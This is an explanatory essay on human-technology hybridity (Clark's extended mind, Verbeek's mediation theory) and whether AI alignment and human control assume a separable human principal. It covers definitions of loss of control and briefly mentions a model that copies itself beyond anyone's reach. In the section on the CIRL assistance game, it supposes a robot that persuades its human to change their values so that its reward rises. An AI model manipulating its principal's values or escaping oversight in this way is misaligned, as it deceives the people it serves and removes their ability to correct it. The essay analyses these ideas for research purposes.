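# Human-technology hybridity and whether human control over AI is a coherent goal

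## What do "human control", "loss of control" and "alignment" assume about humans?

Human-technology hybridity is the idea that technology is part of what makes humans what they are, and not only something they use. Its best-known defenders include Andy Clark, a British philosopher of mind, Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, and Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science and feminism. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, usually assume instead that humans and AI systems are separate. They assume that a human, or humanity, directs the AI system, might lose the power to direct it, and has values that it should serve. If the hybridity theorists are right, that human may already be partly technological, which raises the question of who controls what.

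The difficulty arises even in ordinary office work. On October 30, 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of a generative AI application that helps officials answer questions from members of parliament. According to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* (2026), the application handles everything from searching past answers to drafting the reply, and the agency hopes it will reduce the workload of about 180,000 government employees. Officials still finalise every response, and the agency has promised not to delegate judgment to AI.

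One of these officials might have to answer a question about housing subsidies. The application finds some earlier answers and drafts a new one. She checks the draft against those answers, softens a sentence and approves it. She clearly controls the application, since she can rewrite its draft, discard it or close the program. But the application also selected the answers she checked the draft against, and the draft gave her a first idea of what a reasonable answer looks like. She controls whether the text goes out, but it is harder to say whether she controls what the ministry comes to think about housing subsidies.

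Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not generate answers with them for the media or for TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. Tokyo, by contrast, allows AI drafts but reserves the judgment for officials. Under either rule, someone has to be able to say where the tool's contribution ends and the official's begins.

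### Influence, dependence and being a part

The hybridity claim comes in three strengths. The weakest is that tools influence people, which hardly anyone denies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved toward those the chatbot suggested. The official in Tokyo may likewise come to believe something she first read in a draft.

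A stronger version holds that human capacities depend on tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' unaided ability to detect tumours fell by about 6% after three months of working with AI support. This is one clinical study of one skill, in a field of research that Bengio and colleagues call nascent, but it illustrates how quickly people who do a task well with a tool can become worse at doing it without one. The official's skill at checking may be similarly vulnerable. In an experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with AI assistance, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

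The strongest version of the claim is that tools are part of the person. Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers developed a version of this called the extended mind, the thesis that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. None of the experiments above supports this thesis, because a tool can change people, and they can rely on it heavily, without it becoming part of them.

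Philosophers distinguish *causal influence* from *constitution*. Something causally influences a mind if it changes the mind from outside, and constitutes a mind if it is part of it. A bright lamp changes what someone sees, while the visual cortex, the brain region that processes signals from the eyes, is part of what does the seeing. Removing either would change what the person sees, so the size of an effect can't settle which relation holds, and we need an argument about what counts as part of a mind.

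Whether the application only influences the official or is part of her mind makes a practical difference. If it only influences her, we can sensibly ask what she would think without it, and taking it away lets her think that way again, though perhaps a little out of practice. If it is part of her mind, taking it away is closer to injuring her. "What she would think without it" would then describe someone with fewer abilities, and it's no longer obvious why that person's opinion should be the one that counts.

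### Principals, alignment and control

A principal is the person or group on whose behalf an AI system should act. The word comes from economics, where the employer is the principal and the employee the agent. Even without any philosophical argument, the principal in the official's case could be the official, her minister, the ministry or the public. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its principal, or humanity, wants or values. Bengio and colleagues define it through human intentions, values or norms, and leave open whether these are those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

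Human intent and human values can conflict. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" separately, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second. Both items are needed because a tool that does exactly what a malicious user intends could still violate human values.

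Control has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it similarly, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. In the wide sense, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) prefer in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, it is people's ability to set goals and reliably reach them. The official has almost complete control of her application in the narrow sense, but her control in the wide sense depends on whether the answer she approves is the one she would have been aiming at.

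Alignment also differs from control. An assistant that always wrote what the official wanted but that nobody could switch off would be aligned and out of control. If it stopped on command but biased every answer toward its vendor's interests, it would be misaligned and under narrow control.

All these definitions assume a principal whom an observer can tell apart from the AI and whose goals the observer can identify without reference to the AI. We can call this a *separable principal*.

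### What the official definitions count as a loss

The EU code uses "loss of control" to cover risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use the term only for scenarios in which at least one general-purpose system has come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

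The definitions differ most visibly on recovery. If a developer's engineers spend an afternoon unable to reliably shut down a model and then manage it, they have lost control in the EU code's sense but not in the sense of Bengio and colleagues. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues noticed the same gap in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) between the code and the 2025 edition of the international report, whose definition spoke of "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps that phrase in its glossary alongside a second wording elsewhere, and the two aren't equivalent, because a path back can be clear and still be extremely costly. For people who plan emergency responses, the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters most, and the taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) starts from it.

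A less noticed difference between the definitions is who loses control. The EU code refers to "humans", and Bengio and colleagues refer to "anyone". In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control occurs when *developers* can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. If a stolen model obeys the thief, its developers have lost control of it, but it is still under someone's control.

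None of these definitions explains what makes someone a human on the controlling side, but the scenarios they are mainly meant to cover don't require an explanation. For example, a model that copies itself to servers nobody can reach is not part of a person under any theory of the self, however broad.

Passive loss of control is less clear. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where the broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions or other important social functions. If the official is an example of loss of control at all, she is an example of this kind. Researchers most often set this kind aside. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine control, and move some of the rest to a chapter on human autonomy. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment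 out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also covers only active loss. These are reasonable choices of scope, but they leave out the cases where hybridity would cause trouble for the definitions. To call somebody's reliance on a tool excessive, one needs a view of how much reliance is part of a normal human life, and Clark, Verbeek and Haraway have a great deal to say about that.

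### The separable principal as a piece of mathematics

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest statement of the separable principal. It proposes defining the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method in the title, infers what people want from how they act. That method had two flaws as a way to align a robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach the robot well, because they never show it where the spare beans are.

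The game has this form:

M = ⟨ S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world; s is one of them |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants |
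| R | the reward, a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ |
| P₀ | the probability of each starting combination of state and θ |
| γ | a discount between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less |

A random draw from P₀ sets the first state and θ. The human observes θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. In every round, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible values. The robot can therefore represent everything it needs to know about the human, apart from what is in the current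 state, as a belief about one hidden parameter.

In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, so a θ near 1 means that the human cares mostly about paperclips. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, and the robot starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who maximizes the immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average estimate of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human makes one of each instead, the immediate reward is only 1, but the robot infers that the human values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the human loses 0.02 at first but ends about 4 points ahead.

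In this game, the robot changes what the human does but not θ. The human acts differently because the robot is watching, and the formal definition of the human's strategy takes the robot's past actions as an input. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ static and let only the human observe it. It is drawn at random before the players meet, and T changes the state of the world but never θ.

Suppose θ is 0.5 in the example, so that 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 45. Now suppose the robot could also persuade the human to care only about paperclips, which would move θ to 1. Measured by the new θ, 90 paperclips are worth 90, nearly twice the 50 that the robot could have achieved without changing θ. Measured by the old θ, they are still worth 45. The original game doesn't specify which value is right, because its rules don't allow the robot to change θ.

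A defender of the model could reasonably reply that changeable tastes belong in S, along with the weather and the number of staples, while θ stands for something deeper, such as how the human ranks different ways of acquiring a taste. The robot's persuasion would then be an event in the world that could count as bad under θ. This works mathematically, but it describes people accurately only if they have such a deeper layer and the robot can't change it.

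### Boundary, independence and roles

The game makes it possible to separate three assumptions that everyday talk of "the human" runs together.

The *boundary* assumption is that one can say where the human ends and the AI begins. In the game, the two players' lists of actions, Aᴴ and Aᴿ, don't overlap. The assumption doesn't require that this boundary be the skin.

*Independence* is the assumption that one can identify the human's goals without reference to the AI. In the game, these goals are the fixed θ, drawn before the first round. It follows, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly say, that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information, and that anyone who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in. This presupposes that a correct reward function exists before anyone writes it down.

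The *roles* assumption is that we can distinguish who sets the goals from what carries them out. Both players act in the game, but only the human supplies the goal, and the robot has no θ of its own. Outside the game, these roles can blur. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it deploys to reach them, but allow the two to overlap to any extent. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from safety engineering that models an organisation as controllers acting on the processes they control. They say their framework does not yet fully cover "hybrid human-AI controllers" or systems with no single controller.

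One of the three assumptions can fail while another holds. Two people who write a song together are clearly separate, but they may have no idea which of them decided that it should be sad. A blind woman's cane may be part of how she perceives the street, as some philosophers hold, but she still decides where to walk. An employee who has spent twenty years at one firm may want what the firm taught him to want, but he is clearly distinct from the firm, and nobody doubts who gives the orders.

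For the same reason, a weaker version of the hybridity claim can be as threatening as the strongest one. Only the claim that tools are part of the person directly challenges the assumption of a boundary. But the claim that tools influence people, which has the best experimental support, is enough to cast doubt on the assumption of independence.

Control in the narrow sense seems to require the boundary and the roles. Someone has to give the instruction, something else has to receive it, and it has to matter which is which. This kind of control requires little independence. If the official closes the application because a newspaper, or even another AI system, convinced her that it was unreliable, she has still stopped it. Control in the wide sense requires more independence, because reaching one's goals is worth less if the technology used to reach them also supplied them.

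Loss of control can be active or passive, and the two kinds assume different things about humans. The active kind assumes only a rough boundary between humans and technology, enough to distinguish a runaway system from the people trying to regain control of it. The passive kind assumes distinct roles for humans and systems, because we must be able to tell officials who make decisions from officials who sign off on an application's output. It also assumes that what people care about is partly independent of the systems' influence. People can be said to have lost control over the outcomes they care about only if we can identify those outcomes apart from whatever the systems have led them to accept.

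Alignment seems to depend most on the human's independence from the AI. If the official's opinion about housing subsidies came partly from a year of the assistant's drafts, then the assistant is partly matching its own output when it matches her opinion, and even a perfect match would be weak evidence of alignment. How much this matters depends on what the assistant has to match. She can state her intention for tonight's answer, and a colleague could check the draft against it, wherever the intention came from. But her values can't serve as a fixed standard over the years she works with the assistant unless some part of them remains free of its influence.

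## Why does Andy Clark say humans are natural-born cyborgs?

In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, Clark (2000) wrote that he was becoming a cyborg, although he had no implants and didn't even wear glasses. He meant that human thinking runs partly through things outside the body, such as notes, books and computers. He and Chalmers had published their argument for this view, known as the extended mind, two years earlier.

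### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Tetris players have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's rotation seems to be part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same computation, so anyone who counts the implant's rotation as thinking and not the button's has to explain why being inside the skull matters.

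They draw a rule from this case that Clark later named the parity principle. A part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it does something that we would readily call part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head. Under this principle, we apply the judgments we already make about what goes on in heads consistently to what goes on outside them, without a definition of "cognitive".

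One difference is that the button stays behind when the player goes home. Clark and Chalmers think this objection has some merit, but they think it shows only that the coupling, the two-way interaction between person and thing, has to be reliable. A calculator that is always there when its owner needs it meets that requirement. Brains also lose some of their capacities temporarily when people sleep or drink.

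Clark and Chalmers use a second case to argue that beliefs, as well as mental processing, can extend outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, just as people believe thousands of things that aren't on their minds. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also had his belief before he looked, because the notebook entry was ready to guide him just as Inga's memory was ready to guide her. A man with the same brain but "51st Street" in his notebook would have gone to 51st Street.

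In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark reports that the most common reply is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark answers that we could equally say Inga at first believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody says this, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook with as little thought. This answer depends on Otto's habits, since his case would no longer match hers if he stopped at each entry to wonder who else had been writing in the notebook.

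Clark and Chalmers list four features of the case that make it natural to call the notebook Otto's memory:

1. *Constancy.* Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. *Access.* He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. *Endorsement.* He automatically believes what he reads there.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

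Clark and Chalmers call the requirement of past endorsement arguable, since people may also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark later dropped it. His remaining criteria exclude a book in his home library, and they exclude Google on a phone because people don't automatically believe what a search turns up. Other people usually don't meet the criteria either, though Clark and Chalmers thought that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could serve as the other's memory.

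If beliefs are part of who someone is, then Otto himself extends into his notebook. Clark and Chalmers accept this and suggest that interfering with people's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) consider someone who tears out the page with the museum's address. They take no position on whether the extended mind thesis is true, but argue that if it is, tearing out the page could infringe Otto's right to mental integrity, just as chemically altering the brain circuits behind Inga's memory would infringe hers.

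### Brains suited to tools

Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) argues that healthy people, and not only ill people like Otto, normally rely on outside resources, and that the capacity to take in tools and cultural practices makes humans so different from other species. Its examples include sketchpads, mobile phones and neural implants. Clark writes that no human mind has stayed inside the body since people first spoke, and that today "the mind is just less and less in the head" (quoted in First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*).

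In his 2000 essay, Clark says the brain is good at completing patterns and bad at long chains of logical steps. It can recall the rest of a song from the first bars, but few people can multiply 667 by 999 in their heads. With pen and paper, they multiply 9 by 7, write down the result, multiply 9 by 6 and so on. Each step is a pattern they already know, and the intermediate results are on the paper. Writing an article is similar. A writer rereads old notes, scribbles reactions in the margins of her sources, rearranges the pieces and reacts again. If she then credits her brain with the finished argument, Clark thinks she is crediting only one part of a larger system.

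Pen and paper are valuable because they do what brains do badly, unlike Otto's notebook, which counts as part of his mind because it does what a memory does. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes how a second wave of theorists took up this idea of complementary tools. They moved away from strict parity and asked how closely integrated a person and a tool have become, for example how far the owner has tailored the tool to her needs.

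Clark's biological explanation is more tentative. He suggests that the human cortex is unusually plastic, so experience can build new circuits in it, and that a long childhood leaves time for language and tools to have this effect. Learning would then change the brain circuits people learn with, as well as what they know, and human nature would not be a fixed core with culture wrapped around it. But some biological difference must have allowed humans to start surrounding themselves with language and tools, and Clark says it is largely unresolved what that difference was.

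All this is better evidence that human abilities depend on tools than that tools are parts of minds. Growing up with writing may change a person's brain, but all of her thinking could still happen there. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, as Levy's review of the book recalls, a king refuses the gift of writing because people who rely on it will let their memories weaken. Clark could agree that writing has this effect on the brain, but he would say that a person who writes things down has moved part of her memory, while the king would say she has lost it.

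### The coupling objection

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of the simple mistake of treating things that causally influence cognition as part of it. They joke that if someone asked him why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, he would have to answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. By the same reasoning, a rock doesn't become part of your memory just because you carry it everywhere and trust it completely.

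Adams and Aizawa think that we have to look at what kind of process something is before we can call it cognitive, and they propose two marks of a cognitive process. The first is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. A thought about a tree has this kind of meaning, but the words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what such words mean. The second is how the process works. Human memory follows regularities that they don't expect to find in notebooks, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend beyond the brain in principle, but hold that human minds don't, a position they call "contingent intracranialism" in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*.

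Clark replied in the same volume, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, that the joke applies equally to brains. It would be just as absurd to say that a single neuron in the visual cortex saw a spiral because it was coupled to a monkey. Parts of a thinking system don't have to think by themselves. Clark and Chalmers had meant their conditions to identify when coupling makes something part of such a system, rather than something the system merely uses. As for meaning, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of printed pages, which they read later. The words in those images have meaning only by convention, but he thinks we would all count the images as part of Martian memory.

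This answers the charge that Clark treats anything closely connected to something as part of it, but it doesn't establish that his conditions pick out the right connections. For that he relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in guiding someone's reasoning and behaviour. The example gives no further reason to a reader who isn't already inclined to accept the Martian pages.

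Part of Adams and Aizawa's case is now outdated. To show that brains process information in a special way, they pointed out that phones, computers and other devices couldn't process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Devices now do both. But this is also a problem for Clark, because a chatbot can do a sum by itself, which makes it harder to think of as a mere part than a pencil or a neuron.

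A more modest view, called embedded cognition, accepts everything Clark says about how heavily people rely on tools but doesn't count the tools as part of the mind. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, explain that on this view notebooks and pens belong only to the surroundings that support a mind. In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark argues that the modest view threatens to obscure much that is valuable. One of his reasons, which goes back to 1998, is that it is simpler to say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street than to mention the notebook every time we explain something he does. We do have to mention it if he leaves it on a bus and gets lost, but we would also have to mention Inga's brain if she got lost after a stroke. The parallel holds, but a defender of the modest view can reply that a convenient description needn't be literally true.

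Miłkowski and colleagues doubt that science needs to decide what counts as part of a mind. Researchers can study how a navigator, a chart and a crew together work out a ship's position without settling that question. It matters more in morality and law, as the torn page case illustrates.

### A centre without a fixed boundary

In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Clark argues that the living organism, and above all its brain, brings tools into the mind. The organism builds, selects and maintains the outside structures that help it think, a little like a spider spinning its web. Clark concludes that human cognition is centred on the organism but not confined to it.

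Someone could still exercise control in this case, because Otto chooses what to write in his notebook and when to open it. Even if the notebook is part of his mind, we can distinguish the part that sets goals from the part that serves them.

The philosopher Keith Butler argued that the notebook isn't part of the real cognitive system because the brain always has the final say. Clark replied that the same test could also exclude parts of the brain from the mind. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, everything Inga remembers with the rest of her brain would fall outside her mind. There may also be no single part of the brain that has the final say. Clark can consistently reject Butler's test and keep the organism at the centre, because the brain can be mainly responsible for recruiting tools without marking the limits of the mind.

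It is less clear how much of that work the organism does. Clark says only that the brain is the essential core for now. He adds in his notes that groups have done much of the spinning over long stretches of history, and that individuals often build on structures they inherited. Children, for example, learn long multiplication from a teacher rather than inventing it. Miłkowski and colleagues contrast the extended mind with distributed cognition, an approach that studies whole systems of people and instruments, some of which have several centres or none. Software can also take over some of the selecting that Clark assigned to the organism, as when an assistant picks which of its user's notes to show her each morning.

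### A chatbot, an assistant and an agent

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark holds that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that any particular AI system is part of its user's mind. The conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind give different results for a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations, a personal assistant that stores what its user tells it, and an autonomous agent that works for days in a data centre on a task its user has set.

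| Condition | Chatbot | Assistant with memory | Agent in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Rarely met: most users often act without asking it | Met if she routinely consults it | Not met: most of its work happens without her |
| Access | Met while she has a connection | Met for what it has stored | Met for its reports, seldom for every step |
| Endorsement | Not met by a careful user | Met if she trusts the record as she trusts her memory | Not met for steps she never sees |
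| Past endorsement | Not met for new answers | Met for what she told it, not for what it inferred | Met for the task, not for how the agent carries it out |

The assistant comes closest to the notebook. Suppose a woman has told it that her mother is allergic to penicillin, always asks it when the subject comes up and believes its answers. By Clark's standards, she then believes her mother has the allergy even when she isn't thinking about it. It doesn't matter that the record is on a company's server. Smart points out in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017) that a disconnected smartphone is next to useless for extending a mind, because the extension depends on access to the information, not to the device.

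But assistants also guess, summarise and advise. If this one infers that she would prefer the morning train, she has never accepted that thought, and calling it her belief seems strained. A defender could reply that Clark dropped the requirement of past endorsement, but without it the assistant's maker could give her new beliefs by changing what the assistant retrieves. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a similar worry about notebooks. He argued that other people can falsify what is written in them, so their owners have to guard against deception in a way that the brain doesn't have to guard against its own signals. Clark granted that people double-check much of what they perceive, but not all of it, and he thought that the unchecked cases left room for extended minds. If so, users who trust their assistants without checking have the best claim to an extended mind, but they are also the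 easiest to mislead.

Chatbots run into the same difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail, and infers that people who use a language model well consult it and don't extend their minds with it. The official in Tokyo consults her application in this sense, because she checks its drafts. If she grew careless and approved everything, the application would come closer to being part of her mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic endorsement. It also reports that Clark, Smart and Clowes found in 2025 a structural convergence between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents from an outside store.

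Automatic endorsement separates the notebook from a colleague's advice, so dropping it raises a worry that Tesink and colleagues describe as "cognitive bloat", in which the mind includes almost everything its owner uses. One remedy they discuss, from the philosopher Palermos, is to require that the person and the device continuously influence each other during a task. This rule would exclude a camera used for a single picture but could admit a laptop. It might also admit a chatbot during a long exchange in which each reply shapes the next question.

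Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that generative AI needs a category of its own. Clark had expected tools that adapt to their users to become more like part of the person. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give the example of a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements. It may feel like part of her arm, but it doesn't respond only to her intentions, because it also anticipates her and steers the stroke in ways she doesn't fully notice. A notebook has no such second source of purposeful activity, and the usual conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind don't allow for one. They consider working with generative AI closer to thinking with other people, though not equivalent to it.

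They call their middle category "midtended" cognition, which falls between what a person intends and what merely extends her. In their example, a speaker can't find the right word for a philosopher's prose until a colleague suggests "abstruse", which she adopts because it is what she wanted to say. When an AI system makes suggestions like the colleague's, they count them as part of her own creative process. This description fits software that completes her sentences as she writes better than it fits a chatbot that writes a whole essay on request, which they would class as closer to conversation. A chatbot might therefore occasionally be part of how someone thinks, even though its answers aren't a store of what she believes.

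The case for counting the agent in the data centre as part of its user's mind is the weakest, because it does most of its work without her and she can't endorse steps that she never sees. Distance doesn't explain the difference, since the assistant's records may be in the same building. Clark and Chalmers allowed that an accountant might hold some of a client's beliefs. By analogy, a ledger that the agent keeps and its user trusts could be part of her memory. But the payments the agent makes overnight would still be its own actions and not her thinking, just as an accountant's work is not the client's. The user might even extend the agent's cognition, a possibility that Smart calls human-extended machine cognition. An agent that stops to ask its user a question, takes her answer and carries on is using her a little as Otto uses his notebook.

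## What does Verbeek mean when he says humans and technologies shape each other?

Verbeek looks at what happens to people and their surroundings when they use a particular device, and mostly leaves aside Clark's question of which things belong to a person's mind. He builds on the work of Don Ihde, the American philosopher who founded postphenomenology, the study of how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. Verbeek developed it into mediation theory, the view that technologies help shape both the people who have the experience and the world they experience.

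### Four relations between people and devices

Phenomenology, the older tradition that Ihde revised, describes experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Its central term is intentionality, which here means being directed at something and has little to do with making plans. A person who sees or thinks always sees something or thinks about something. Ihde added that this directedness usually involves a device. Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, sets out the four relations that Ihde distinguished, using an arrow for the person's directedness and a dash for a connection that the schema leaves unspecified.

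| Relation | Schema | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Looking at a street through glasses |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading the temperature off a thermometer |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | Taking money from a cash machine |
| Background | human (– technology – world) | Working while the air conditioning hums |

A woman who wears glasses hardly notices them, so the brackets put them on her side of the arrow. The thermometer is on the side of the world, because she has to read it to learn about the weather. This relation is called "hermeneutic", which means having to do with interpretation. In an alterity relation (from the Latin for "other"), she deals with the machine itself. The air conditioning affects how the room feels to her without her attending to it.

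A person's relation to the same device can change. Verbeek (2008) notes in *De grens van de mens* ("The limit of the human") that a learner driver focuses on the pedals and the gear stick, while an experienced driver focuses on the road. The Tokyo official could probably have all four relations with her application in one afternoon. She reads its summary of past answers, types a request and waits for the reply, lets it finish a sentence while she thinks about housing, and never notices how it ranked the files.

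Radio telescopes detect radiation that no eye can see and turn it into an image. There is no unaided view of the star for the image to match, so the telescope does more than give a clearer view of something people could in principle see without it.

### Using a device and merging with it

*Cyborg intentionality* distinguishes three ways in which directedness can be partly technological. Verbeek calls the most common one *mediated* intentionality, which covers all of Ihde's human-technology relations except alterity. Verbeek's examples include phone calls and reading a thermometer. People do the hearing and reading, but they couldn't have these experiences without the device.

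*Hybrid* intentionality arises when the human and the technology merge. Verbeek mentions pacemakers, antidepressants, and microchips implanted to improve the vision of visually impaired people. His schema for these cases, (human/technology) → world, replaces Ihde's dash with a slash. He says that when someone uses a hearing aid, we can still distinguish the human's share in the experience from the device's, but after an implant has physically altered the body, we no longer can, and a new entity has the experience.

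This way of separating use from merger is hard to defend. An engineer can often say precisely what a chip contributes, and a doctor may be able to switch it off. What years of reading and writing have contributed to someone's reasoning is much harder to specify, even though they involve no implant. Clark would also object to giving the inside of the body such importance. He thinks Otto's notebook can be part of Otto's mind, while in Ihde's scheme it would be something Otto reads.

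In *composite* intentionality, the device has a directedness of its own. A sound recorder picks up background noise that a listener ignores because she is following the conversation. Verbeek therefore replaces the dash in Ihde's hermeneutic relation with a second arrow: human → (technology → world). The person is directed at the result of the device's own directedness toward the world. Verbeek finds examples in art. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight with exposures of several hours, so that passing animals and ripples on a lake disappear and only lasting features remain visible. The group De Realisten photographs identically shaped objects made of different materials, such as wood and bronze. Seen through a 3D viewer, the photographs blend into an object that doesn't exist anywhere else.

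A device can shape someone's judgment without being conscious or wanting anything. *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?* gives the example of a system that has no goals but steers a doctor's judgment by showing her only some of the possible treatments. Similarly, the official who checks a draft against answers that the application found is working from a selection.

### Extension, opponent or hybrid

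In *Beyond Interaction* (2015), Verbeek contrasts three views of technology: as an extension of humans, as their opponent, and as part of a hybrid. *De grens van de mens* makes a similar case against the first two. On the extension view, people set goals and use technology merely as an instrument to reach them, which Verbeek considers too "thin" an account. The car, for instance, allowed people to live far from their work, and so helped create the separation between work and free time that many now take for granted.

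In the opponent picture, technology follows its own logic and alienates people from themselves and their surroundings. Verbeek finds this picture too "thick", because people influence how technology develops, and its effects depend on how they fit it into their lives. The car, for example, began as sports equipment. It could change where people lived only after they came to see it as long-distance transport and built roads for it.

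Verbeek objects more deeply that both pictures put humans and technology in separate domains, and that the opponent picture then treats every closer connection as an invasion. If having a car helped form a commuter's idea of a normal life, the car didn't take autonomy from an already finished person. On this view, people should ask what kind of connection with technology they want rather than try to keep the two apart. Verbeek compares ethicists who merely reject new technologies to someone pulling an emergency brake that isn't connected to anything.

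Verbeek supports this with the history of anaesthesia. Critics at first condemned it on moral grounds, but today it would be immoral to operate without it. The standards people use to judge a technology can therefore change along with it. But the example is persuasive partly because nearly everyone now approves of anaesthesia. People can also get used to something harmful, and their approval would then prove little.

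*The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* disputes the claim that earlier critics of technology failed to see how entangled it is with human life, and argues that they differ from Verbeek mainly in how they judge the entanglement. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) partly concedes this, saying that positions like those of the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas recognise very close relations between humans and technologies. One can accept his description and still be alarmed by it. For example, years at slot machines may have formed a gambler's desires, but the machines' design can still conflict with his interests. Verbeek, who draws on Michel Foucault for the idea that people can work on what shapes them, would agree that some relations with technology are better than others, but he rejects the idea that the good ones leave people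 unchanged.

### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's most detailed example is ultrasound in pregnancy. When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered two routine scans. The first, between the 10th and 12th weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, checked for defects, from heart conditions to a harelip. Its timing mattered because Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

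The image on the screen is realistic but not neutral. It shows a fetus less than ten centimetres long at about the size of a newborn baby, floating in space as if already outside its mother's body. Once parents can see the sex, they can start using a name. Verbeek argues that all this encourages them to regard the fetus as a separate person. The scan also makes the fetus a patient, because software measures its body and doctors use the measurements to estimate risks of disease. Defects that parents would once have discovered at birth become preventable suffering.

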